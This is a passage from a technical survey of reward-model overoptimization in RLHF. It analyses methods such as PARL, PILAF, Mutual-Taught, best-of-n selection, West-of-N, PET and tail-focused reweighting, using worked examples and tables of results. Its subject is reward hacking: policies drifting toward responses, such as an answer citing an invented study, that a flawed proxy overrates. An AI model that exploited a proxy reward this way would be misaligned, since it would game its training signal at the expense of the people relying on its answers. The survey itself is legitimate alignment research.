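where s is how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters, L is how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. They also show that retraining can fail if any of these assumptions is dropped. For instance, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In the tone example the corresponding factor is 1/β, so the forecasts converge only if β is above 1. The loss of a neural reward model does not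 have the required curvature, so the theorem explains why the KL penalty helps without guaranteeing that retraining converges in practice.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows for squared loss that changing how often each input appears does not change the best predictor, if the model class is unrestricted and every input still appears. Since people's preferences between given responses do not depend on the reward model, the forecast and its circularity matter only because real reward models are misspecified and have limited data.

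### Anticipating the effect of the reward model

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, try to account for the reward model's influence directly. They write RLHF as a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem finds the policy that maximises a given reward. The outer problem chooses the reward parameters ν to maximise the average log-likelihood of people's choices between responses from that policy. Write U for the log-likelihood of one comparison and π_ν for the policy that maximises reward ν. The gradient is then

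average of ∇U + average of U · ∇log P_ν(pair),

where both averages are over pairs from π_ν and P_ν is the probability that π_ν generates the pair. The term with ∇U is ordinary reward fitting. The other term accounts for the fact that changing the reward changes which pairs the policy generates, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that standard RLHF omits it.

Computing this term means working out how the best policy responds to a small change in reward. The formula assumes that the inner problem has a single solution, and it requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a language model with billions of parameters, that matrix is far too large to compute directly. The A-PARL algorithm alternates several policy updates with one reward update. On simulated robot-control tasks, it needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

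The outer objective is a more basic problem. A reward model can raise this likelihood by making people's choices more predictable, as the performatively optimal coin model does. Even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69 on pairs of equally good responses, since nobody can predict those choices, but only 0.19 on pairs whose gold rewards differ by 3. If a policy always gave the best answer, it would produce only ties, and a perfect reward model would have its worst possible likelihood. The extra term can therefore push the reward toward policies whose responses vary widely in quality. PARL's general form allows other outer objectives. Average gold reward would avoid this problem, but people would then have to judge the quality of each policy that a candidate reward would produce.

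### PILAF: sampling on both sides of the current policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing new pairs of responses to label, using policies slightly ahead of and slightly behind the current one in training. The rule does not reweight old pairs, although its formula implies a way to do so.

They developed it for DPO, where the policy doubles as the reward model, with r(y) = β·log(π(y)/μ(y)). The rule uses two modified versions of the policy:

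π⁺(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(r(y)) and π⁻(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(−r(y)).

The sampler π⁺ shifts π toward responses with a higher proxy reward, and it equals the policy after further training with a KL penalty of 1. The sampler π⁻ shifts π toward responses with a lower proxy reward. Some pairs are mixed, with one response from π⁺ and one from π⁻, and the rest take both responses from π. In the theoretical version, the share of mixed pairs depends on the normalising constants of π⁺ and π⁻. The practical version makes half the pairs mixed and applies the shifts token by token. In the bread example, where β is 1.44, π⁺ would produce D 41% of the time and π⁻ would produce A 80% of the time, so PILAF would often ask people to compare the answers whose proxy rewards differ most.

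To see why this helps, take a pair with gold difference Δ\* and proxy difference Δ, and let g be the difference between the gradients of the two proxy rewards. Reward fitting changes the parameters in the direction

[σ(Δ\*) − σ(Δ)] · g, averaged over the labelled pairs.

The true objective, J, is the average gold reward minus the KL penalty. Its gradient, in pairwise form, points in the direction

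[Δ\* − Δ] · g, averaged over pairs from π.

The two differ because the sigmoid σ flattens out when the difference Δ is large. Raising Δ from 0 to 1 changes the predicted vote from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 changes it only from 95% to 98%. When the labelled pairs come from π, errors on pairs with very different proxy scores therefore have little effect on the reward fit, although they affect the policy just as much as errors on pairs with similar scores.

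PILAF compensates by drawing such pairs more often. Its probability of drawing a pair, relative to drawing both responses from π, is proportional to 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), which equals 1/σ′(Δ), where σ′ is the slope of σ. For small errors, σ(Δ\*) − σ(Δ) is about σ′(Δ)·(Δ\* − Δ), so σ′(Δ) cancels and the average points along the gradient of J. The remaining term grows with the square of the proxy's error. Its bound contains the factor 1 + e^(2R), where R is the largest absolute reward, and this factor is about 400 for R = 3. The result is therefore most useful when the proxy is nearly right.

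Feng and colleagues also claim that, if the reward model can represent the gold reward exactly, PILAF makes the parameter estimates most precise in the directions to which J is most sensitive. The expected loss in J would then shrink roughly as d/n, for d parameters and n comparisons, whatever the shape of the gold reward. This result covers random error in the labels but not a misspecified reward model.

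#### The same rule as weights on old pairs

Dividing PILAF's pair distribution by the data distribution gives the weight for an old comparison:

w(y₁, y₂) = [π(y₁)·π(y₂) / (μ(y₁)·μ(y₂))] · (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) / 4.

The term in brackets is the weight for the current policy. The theoretical version of PILAF also weights prompts so that the normalising constants cancel, so developers would know every term in this formula. The extra factor is 1 when the proxy scores the responses equally, 1.3 when the scores differ by 1, 2.4 when they differ by 2 and 5.5 when they differ by 3.

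In the bread example, PILAF raises the weight of C against D from 12.5 to 15.9 and that of A against D from 3.1 to 17.3. The proxy puts D three points above A, but people slightly prefer A, so the A–D comparisons do correct a mistake. Even so, the PILAF weights don't improve the overall fit here. For the reward model that adds c points for each step from A to D, a least-squares fit to the gold differences on pairs from π, which is what the policy gradient needs, gives c = 0.27. Weighting for the current policy gives 0.20, and the PILAF weights give only 0.01. The proxy that defines the weights is off by 6 points on B against D, which is much too large an error for the small-error approximation. Recomputing the weights with the new scores brings c back to about 0.2, because the extra factor is close to 1 when scores differ little. Anyone who used PILAF as a reweighting rule would therefore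 have to update the weights while fitting.

#### Experiments

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In place of human annotators, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model that only indicated which of two responses was better. New labels arrive once per pass through the prompts in iterative DPO and at every training step in online DPO.

| Sampling rule | Iterative: gold reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: J | Online: gold reward | Online: KL | Online: J |
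|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from π | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 by proxy | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One from π, one from μ | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest J in both settings. In iterative DPO, it matched the other rules' final rewards with about 40% less training. In online DPO, its gold reward was almost the same as when both responses came from π, and most of the improvement in J came from a smaller KL divergence. When Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted to old data, the difference was larger, with J at −6.19 for PILAF and −7.93 for sampling from π. PILAF needs the same number of labels as ordinary sampling but about 1.5 times the computation to generate a pair.

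The figures have no error bars, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. It includes no rule that uses π⁺ without π⁻, so the gain could come from comparing responses that are further apart. Feng and colleagues extend the derivation to PPO with a separate reward model, assuming that policy training reaches its exact optimum, but all their experiments use DPO.

### Mutual-Taught: treating the updated policy as the winner

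Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, need no forecast, because they update the policy first and adapt the reward model afterwards. They also do without new human labels. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Train the policy with DPO on its own responses, ranked by the current reward model.
2. Generate one response to each new prompt from the updated policy and one from the previous policy, and record the updated policy's response as the winner.
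3. Refit the reward model on these pairs, then use it in the next iteration.

Shi and colleagues use two safeguards to limit the damage from bad labels. They drop a pair if the reward model scores the supposed winner lower than the loser by more than one standard deviation. They also keep the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy according to the reward model, and they stop if that checkpoint wins less than 60% of the time.

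Two iterations of Mutual-Taught raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to judge chat responses, from 23.1% to 54.1%. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 43.4% after two iterations and 47.2% after three. Not all of this difference comes from updating the reward model. After one iteration, when both policies had trained using only the original reward model, Mutual-Taught already led by 38.4% to 33.6%, perhaps because of the checkpoint selection.

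An ablation gives a cleaner estimate. In the main runs, Shi and colleagues mixed comparisons between the updated and previous policies' responses with pairs ranked by the original reward model. Using only those ranked pairs lowered the win rate by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions. Using only the comparisons between policies hurt the policy less but made the reward model slightly worse on a general test. The updated reward model also helped another policy, Mistral-7B, which reached 46.8% when trained with it and 42.0% when trained with the original.

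The labels are right only if the update improved the policy, and under overoptimization it may not have. In the bread example, when training moves the policy from μ to π, the updated policy's answer has the higher gold reward in 59% of the pairs whose answers differ. In the next round, this falls to 45% because the updated policy writes D so often. The filter can't catch this error because it relies on the same proxy, which rates D highest. Refitting on such pairs would raise D's score further.

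Here the reward model influences its own labels, which doesn't happen when humans make the comparisons. Hardt analyses a version of this feedback in which each outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the model's own prediction. Under squared loss with a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining converges when |b| is below 1 + δ and generally diverges when it is above. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* describes a related result for generative models trained on their own output: retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. In Mutual-Taught, all the new comparisons are generated, but Shi and colleagues restart each refit from the original reward model, which keeps some connection to human judgement. When they extended training to four iterations, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.7% to 44.9% over the first three, then fell to 40.3% in the fourth. The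 stopping rule detected the decline, since the fourth iteration's best checkpoint won only 57.7% of the time.

### Known present, uncertain future

A look-ahead target is risky because the forecast may be wrong, whereas developers know the current policy exactly and can compute the probability it assigns to any response. In the tone example with β = 1/3, aiming at π lowered the average gold reward to −2.5, but aiming at the naive forecast lowered it to −25. The ideal target was only a quarter of the way from π to that forecast, and developers could not have known this without knowing how the gold reward curves.

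The choice of target matters less when each policy update is small. Suppose β is 10 and engineers refit the reward model at each new policy, which also becomes the reference for the KL penalty. The first step moves the mean tone from −1 to −0.9. The slope that fits the old policy is 1 and the slope that fits the new one is 0.9, so correcting toward π is nearly right. However, bringing the mean within 0.1 of neutral takes 22 refits. With refits as rare as OCRM's, a look-ahead target could make more difference, but engineers would also have to predict the policy further ahead.

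PILAF's look-ahead is short in practice. Its experiments used β = 0.1, which makes π⁺ proportional to π·(π/μ)^0.1. Another full round of training with the same penalty would give a policy proportional to π·(π/μ), a shift from π ten times as large in log-probability. Pessimistic reward training, which lowers the proxy reward where there is little supporting data, doesn't require predicting the later policy.

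Reweighting old comparisons toward a distant target also reduces precision. In the bread example, targeting the further-trained policy raises the weight of C against D from 12.5 to 57. Under the worst-case bound proved by Ackermann and colleagues, 100,000 comparisons would then give the same guarantee as about 30 unweighted ones, compared with 640 when the target is π. PILAF, PARL and Mutual-Taught avoid this loss by collecting or generating new comparisons, so their results don't show whether reweighting old ones toward a future policy would work.

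## Correcting toward best-of-n selected responses

Some systems run best-of-n on a fixed policy instead of training a policy against the reward model, and return only the winner, the response the reward model scores highest. Developers also use best-of-n to filter training data, keeping the winners and training the next policy to imitate them. Both uses discard the other n − 1 responses, so overrating a response does harm only if that response wins. Developers might therefore reasonably want the reward model to be most accurate on winners.

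### Weights that depend only on rank

Let u again be a response's position in the ranking by proxy reward, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Winners have density n·u^(n−1) on this scale and ordinary draws have density 1, so the importance weight is

w(y) = n·u^(n−1).

The weight reaches its maximum, n, for the highest-ranked response, so a response counts at most n times and a pair at most n² times. With n = 64, a response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34, one at the 95th has 2.5 and one at the 90th has 0.08. Only the top 6% of responses have a weight above 1. Both responses are in that top 6% in only about 4 of 1,000 comparisons, so the fit depends on a small part of the dataset.

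These weights are easy to compute. If the labelled responses came from the policy that generates the n draws, developers don't need the probability of any text. They can sample more responses to the same prompt, score them, and count how many score below the labelled one. The weights are also capped, which is an advantage. By contrast, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the ratio of the policy KL-penalised training would produce to the starting policy can grow exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β.

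The KL divergence of the winners from μ is the average of log w over the winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a KL divergence of 3.2 for n = 64 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. If there are few possible responses, each one occupies a range of positions. Merging the positions in a range cannot increase the KL divergence, so the formula is then an upper bound. In the bread example, the winners of best-of-64 have a KL divergence of 2.9 from μ.

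### When more draws stop helping

Gui and colleagues study how the gold reward of the winner depends on n. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at position u, which they call the calibration curve. The average gold reward of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

In the bread example, Q is 0 for the bottom 72% of the ranking (answer A), 3 for the next 16% (B), 2 for the next 10% (C) and −1 for the top 2% (D). The average gold reward is 0.66 for a single draw and 1.71 for best-of-7. It then falls to 0.59 for best-of-32, which is worse than a single draw, and to −0.18 for best-of-64.

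The effect of one more draw is

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ·(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner. The factor uⁿ·(1 − u) is the probability that the first n draws all lie below u and the next one lies above it. This factor is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of an extra draw depends mostly on the part of the ranking near the current winner. In the bread example, Q first falls at u = 0.88, and n/(n + 1) reaches 0.88 at about n = 7, where V peaks. Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q, so if Q rises and then falls, developers can stop at the first n where another draw doesn't help.

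A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000. A test on 32 responses per prompt therefore can't show that best-of-1,000 is safe.

#### Why the top of the ranking can be bad

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward has a maximum. A very high proxy reward could come from a good response or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

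With Gaussian errors, each further point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score has to come from a response near the maximum gold reward, and V keeps rising with n. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per point, V levels off. For example, if half of all answers are correct, being correct adds one point, and each point of error makes a score e times rarer, then 73% of the highest-scoring answers are correct however large n is. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t errors, one more point hardly changes the probability once the error is large. An extreme score therefore gives almost no information about quality, and V returns to the average of a random draw. For a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and half of all answers correct, V peaks at n = 11.

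Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations up to n = 512. A fall never occurred with Gaussian errors but always occurred with Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the fall was predicted only at n above 512.

The Gaussian result depends on errors being equally large for good and bad responses. If errors are largest for the worst responses, those responses get the highest scores, and best-of-n can do worse than random selection. A reward model that is reliable on ordinary answers but erratic on strange ones might well have such errors. In one simulated case where V fell, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

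#### Tests on real responses

Gui and colleagues then used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four policies. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They paired each of these five tasks with each of 13 learned reward models, which gave 65 cases. In six cases, all in programming, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than the average response.

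With one of these six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start. The largest loss was 17.1 points, for InternLM2-7B, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points even with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. A cap on n chosen using half of the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 9.2 points in the six cases and 0.85 points across all 65 cases.

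In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of the four reward models showed a statistically supported fall when given both the question and the answer. One model did when given only the answer, but Gui and colleagues found that a change in the chat format could explain that fall.

So for values of n like these, most of the reward models didn't need a correction to keep best-of-n from doing harm. A correction might still have helped them select better responses, but the experiments didn't test that.

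### Why winners score too high

Even when the winner is a good response, its proxy reward is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in business decisions. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates of their values have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses the project with the highest estimate gets 0.85 less than expected on average.

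The disappointment persists when the options' true values differ. In a correction to that article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that it is 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, not 0.22 as they first reported.

With 64 equally good responses and the same error distribution, the winner's score would be too high by 2.34 on average. If the gold rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the winner has an average proxy reward of 3.31 and an average gold reward of 1.66. The winner's average proxy reward is then about twice its average gold reward, even though the reward model is unbiased on μ.

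Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the example with 64 varied responses, the adjustment halves every score, which makes the winner's score right on average but doesn't change which response wins. An adjustment improves the selection only if some scores are less reliable than others. For instance, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one style of response and 2 in another, the right adjustment multiplies the first style's scores by 0.8 and the second's by 0.2. A score of 4 in the unreliable style then becomes 0.8, and ranks below a score of 2 in the reliable style, which becomes 1.6.

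Reweighting toward best-of-n winners does little to correct overrating that winners share, because Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two scores. If both responses in a pair are typical winners, their shared overrating cancels out, so the comparison helps rank winners against each other but doesn't show whether winners in general are overrated. Learning that requires comparisons between winners and ordinary responses, which get little weight under the product w(y₁)·w(y₂).

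### Refitting changes the winners

In the bread example, the reward model adds c points for each step from A to D. When c is above zero, best-of-64 returns D 73% of the time and C 27%. If engineers weight the comparisons to match these winners, nearly all the useful ones compare C with D. People choose C over D 95% of the time, so the best fit is c = −3.

That is right about C and D, but it reverses the whole ranking. Best-of-64 now almost always returns A, the vague answer. The average gold reward rises from −0.18 to 0, which is still below the 0.66 average for a random draw. Comparisons of A with B and C would have shown that A is worse than both, but the weights excluded these comparisons because best-of-64 never selected A under the old scores.

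Recomputing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Almost every pair of new winners compares A with A, which gives no training signal. The rare exceptions mostly compare A with B, and fitting to those would make c positive again, so D would start winning again. A reward model with more parameters could lower D's score without raising A's, but its winners would also change after each refit, and the old weights couldn't be used to check whether the new winners' scores are accurate. In this example, keeping c positive and reducing n to 7 works better than any refit at n = 64.

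### Training on selected responses

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used selection to create new comparisons in *West-of-N*. They drew 64 responses to a prompt from the supervised fine-tuned policy and used a preference model to pick the best and worst. They paired these two, with the best marked as the winner, and trained a new reward model on equal parts human and synthetic comparisons. They had trained the preference model on half of the available human data, so they could compare the synthetic pairs with the other half.

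They compared several ways of making synthetic pairs for summarizing Reddit posts. The win rate below is how often the best-of-64 response beat a response from the original policy, according to a separate preference model.

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, ranked by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
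| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and the worst response | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairing the best response with a random one lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons but improved best-of-64, as one would expect if accuracy on winners matters more for selection. When Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure, using each new reward model to label the next set of pairs, the quality of the chosen responses kept rising while the gain in accuracy on human comparisons shrank. Adding synthetic pairs to half of the human labels helped about as much as adding the other half, or more.

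The labels come from the same kind of model that has to be corrected. Pace and colleagues prove that as n grows, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε if the preference model's predicted probabilities are within ε of the truth for every pair. But this condition must also hold for the extreme responses that selection finds, where the model is most likely to be wrong. In the bread example, the best of 64 by proxy reward is usually D and the worst is always A, so the method would usually label D as better, although people prefer A. Pace and colleagues looked for a decline as n grew and found none up to 64, but their pairs could still contain mistakes that the preference model and the judge share.

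#### PET: redrawing the winners at every step

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid stale winners by selecting new ones after every update. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

(average r of its own best-of-n winners) − (average r of reference responses) + λ · (loss on the human comparisons).

At each step, the method draws n responses per prompt, selects the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a response from the supervised fine-tuned policy. The last term keeps the reward model consistent with people's choices. If the comparisons contain good evidence that a selected response deserves its score, lowering the score raises the loss on those comparisons, which balances the downward pressure. If they contain little evidence about that kind of response,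 its score falls.

PET therefore treats high scores without support in the data as suspect, without requiring a judgment about whether a particular winner is bad. The difference between winners and reference responses also provides a way to lower the scores of winners as a group, which product weights lack.

Xu and colleagues prove that the responses the resulting reward model selects are nearly as good as those of any best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. They assume that the model class contains the gold reward, so the theorem does not apply to the misspecified case, where reweighting is supposed to help.

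PET was tested with 1-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each selected summary with one written by a person, and the measure was how often the selected summary won.

| Number of draws n | Ordinary reward model | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better than the ordinary reward model at every n, but its advantage at n = 128 was only 2.6 points, no larger than the swings in PET's own results from one n to the next. The ordinary reward model's selections kept improving up to n = 128, so PET's gain came from choosing better responses rather than from preventing a decline.

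### What coverage allows

Huang and colleagues ask how good best-of-n can be when the reward model's average squared error on responses from μ is ε². The cap on the weights gives an immediate answer for the winners:

average squared error on winners = average over μ of w(y)·(r(y) − r\*(y))² ≤ n·ε².

The typical error on winners can therefore be up to √n times as large as on μ, or eight times for n = 64. This worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated on the highest-scoring responses.

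Drawing more responses also has a benefit, since a good response has to be among the n before the reward model can choose it. To measure how hard that is, Huang and colleagues compare μ with some better policy π\*. Their coverage coefficient C is the average of π\*(y)/μ(y) over responses from π\*. It is 1 if the two policies agree and large if μ rarely writes what π\* writes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the gold reward best-of-n loses relative to π\* is at most about

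R·C/n + √n·ε,

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls with n and the second rises. With the best choice of n, the loss is about (R·C·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot guarantee a better dependence on ε in general, and that no selection method can guarantee a loss below ¼·√(C·ε²). When ε is small, the guarantee for best-of-n is much the weaker of the two.

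Best-of-n does better if the ratio π\*(y)/μ(y) never exceeds a constant C_max. Setting n to roughly C_max times a logarithm then gives a loss of about √(C_max·ε²). Requiring a small C_max is stricter than requiring a small C, because one response that π\* produces far more often than μ makes C_max large even if it hardly changes the average. When answers are either right or wrong and π\* draws evenly from the right ones, C and C_max are equal, and best-of-n is close to optimal.

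Reweighting toward winners could reduce the error term. If the squared error on the actual winners were ε² instead of n·ε², the factor √n would disappear. But the comparison with π\* also requires the reward model to score good responses accurately when they currently lose. In the bread example, B has the highest gold reward but almost never wins best-of-64, so weighting by wins nearly excludes it. To cover errors on both winners and good responses that lose, the target would have to include some strong responses that the reward model scores too low, and developers don't know in advance which those are.

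Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change the selection rule. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, approximately samples from

μ(y)·max(0, (r(y) − t)/b),

where b controls the caution and t makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the threshold t, a response's weight grows in proportion to its score, so one very high score can't take over the whole distribution. Further draws only bring the method closer to the same distribution, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

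On grade-school mathematics with a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The value of b was tuned for each case, and many of the differences on other tasks were within the margin of error. Here too, whether choosing from many samples lowered accuracy depended largely on the quality of the reward model.

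### When reinforcement learning can use the same target

The best-of-n target suits methods that train a policy to imitate the selected responses. If developers fine-tune a policy on responses selected by best-of-64, its outputs should roughly follow the distribution targeted by the weights. In the next round, they would sample from the new policy and would have to base both the ranking and the weights on that policy.

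The best-of-n target also suits reinforcement learning on ranks. If developers replace the proxy reward with log u, where u is a response's position in the ranking, the exact solution of KL-penalised training is proportional to μ(y)·exp(log u/β). With β = 1/(n − 1), this becomes μ(y)·u^(n−1), the best-of-n distribution.

With the usual rewards, KL-penalised training and best-of-n selection can produce very different distributions even at the same KL divergence. Suppose the scores of responses from μ follow a normal distribution. KL-penalised training shifts this distribution upward without narrowing it. At a KL divergence of 3.17, the same as best-of-64, the shift is 2.52 standard deviations. Responses selected by best-of-64 score slightly lower on average, at 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but they are much less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 instead of 1.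 The trained policy therefore produces responses with extreme scores far more often. About 12% of its responses would fall in the top 0.01% of scores under μ, compared with 0.6% of those selected by best-of-64.

PET provides some evidence that a correction made on best-of-n responses can also help on other responses. Xu and colleagues used PPO to train policies against the ordinary reward model and against PET's reward model, which they had fine-tuned on best-of-64 responses. The table shows win rates against human summaries, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

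| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed and the policy trained on PET's reward model did not, although it moved much further from its starting point than best-of-64 would. But the best result with PET is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty, too little to count as an improvement. PET also kept lowering scores as the winners changed during fine-tuning, which a single set of weights on old comparisons can't do.

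A fixed best-of-n target therefore poorly matches a policy trained hard on raw scores. In the example with normal scores, the trained policy produces responses from the top 0.01% more than 1,000 times as often as μ, while best-of-64 weights count each of them at most 64 times. Raising n raises that cap but shifts weight away from the more ordinary responses that make up most of the policy's output.

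## Correcting toward the high-reward tail

As training continues, the policy produces more responses from the top of the proxy ranking. Developers might therefore want the reward model to be accurate there and care little about the rest. A target restricted to the top tenth of responses from μ gives each response in that tail a weight of 10 and each pair of them a weight of 100. All other comparisons get zero weight, so only about one in a hundred old comparisons is still used.

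### The case for the tail

Zhang and colleagues support this target with an exact formula. They scale gold rewards so that the rewards of responses from μ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's gold reward is then the share of μ's responses that it beats, and a policy's average gold reward is its win rate against μ. The proxy reward is r = f(r\*), where f can reorder the responses but must keep the scores evenly distributed.

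KL-penalised training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). At proxy reward u, the trained policy therefore has density

e^(u/β) / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1)),

whatever f is. The KL divergence from μ is the average logarithm of this density, so it depends only on β. For small β it is close to log(1/β) − 1. A bad reward model thus moves the policy exactly as far as a good one, and only the win rate differs:

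win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1)).

Here f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of the response whose proxy reward is u. The factor e^(u/β) gives the most weight to responses with the highest proxy reward. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of μ's responses makes up (e¹⁰ − e⁹)/(e¹⁰ − 1), or 63%, of the trained policy's outputs, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues plot the win rate against the KL divergence for several kinds of error. In the curves they label "top c% wrong", the proxy reverses the order of the best c% of responses and ranks the others correctly. In "worst c% wrong", it reverses the order of the worst c%. Their formula gives these win rates:

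| Proxy reward | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.03 (KL 2.5) | β = 0.01 (KL 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Top 10% wrong | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Top 50% wrong | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| Worst 50% wrong | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Worst 90% wrong | 64% | 94% | 99% |

Ranking errors among the worst half of responses have almost no effect. When the ranking of the top half is reversed, the win rate rises from 50% to about 63% at a KL divergence of 0.6, then falls back toward 50%, much like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. They calculate that ranking the top 40% correctly is nearly optimal.

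How small the tail can be depends on how far training goes. At β = 0.1, training on a proxy that is right only about the top tenth of responses gives a 64% win rate, compared with 89% for a proxy that is wrong only about the top tenth. By β = 0.03, the first proxy gives the higher win rate. However far training goes, reversing the order within the top tenth does limited harm. The win rate settles near 90%, because every response in the top tenth still beats at least 90% of responses from μ.

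Reinforcement learning often goes much further than this. At a KL divergence of 9, the formula puts 99% of the policy's responses in the top 0.02% of μ's. Real policies are less extreme because part of their divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

### Two different tails

The u in the integral is a position in the proxy ranking, so the exponential weight is largest for responses with a high proxy reward. Whether they also have a high gold reward depends on f. In the examples above, errors only reorder responses within the top or within the bottom. The same responses are therefore at the top of both rankings, so these examples can't show whether the high-proxy or the high-gold tail matters.

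Suppose instead that the proxy ranks the worst 5% of responses above all the others and makes no other mistake. The same formula gives a win rate of 56% at β = 0.1, 21% at β = 0.03 and 5% at β = 0.01. The proxy orders the best responses perfectly, but the policy still learns to write the worst ones, so accuracy among the best responses is enough only if no bad response scores above them.

The formula is also limited because it makes the proxy a fixed function of the gold reward, so two equally good responses must get the same score. Real reward models don't score this way. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using programs that convert a fraction to a decimal. Of two incorrect programs, one has an obvious bug and gets a low score, while the other mixes up two correct approaches and gets a high score. Of two correct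 programs, the one that crams several steps into a line gets a low score.

This limitation goes away if f⁻¹(u) is replaced with Q(u), the average gold reward of responses at proxy position u. Training changes a response's probability only according to its proxy reward, so the mix of good and bad responses at each position is the same as under μ. The formula then gives the average gold reward for any pattern of errors, and the replacement doesn't change the KL divergence. Q is the calibration curve that Gui and colleagues used for best-of-n, where stronger selection could also do harm if Q fell near the top.

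In the bread example, the tail by gold reward contains B and C, and the tail by proxy reward contains C and D. The reward model has a separate score for each answer, starting from the old scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Refitting on a pair of answers then moves their scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The last column shows the average gold reward after one more round of training from π.

| Comparisons used | New scores for A, B, C, D | Average gold reward |
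|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.91 |
| Gold tail (B with C) | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1.02 |
| Proxy tail (C with D) | 0, 1, 4, 1 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0, 3.7, 2.7, −0.3 | 2.30 |

The gold-tail comparisons correctly put B above C but leave D, the answer with the invented study, at the top, so with more training the policy would still end up writing D. The proxy-tail comparisons remove D from the top but leave B far below C, so the policy would end up writing C, the padded answer.

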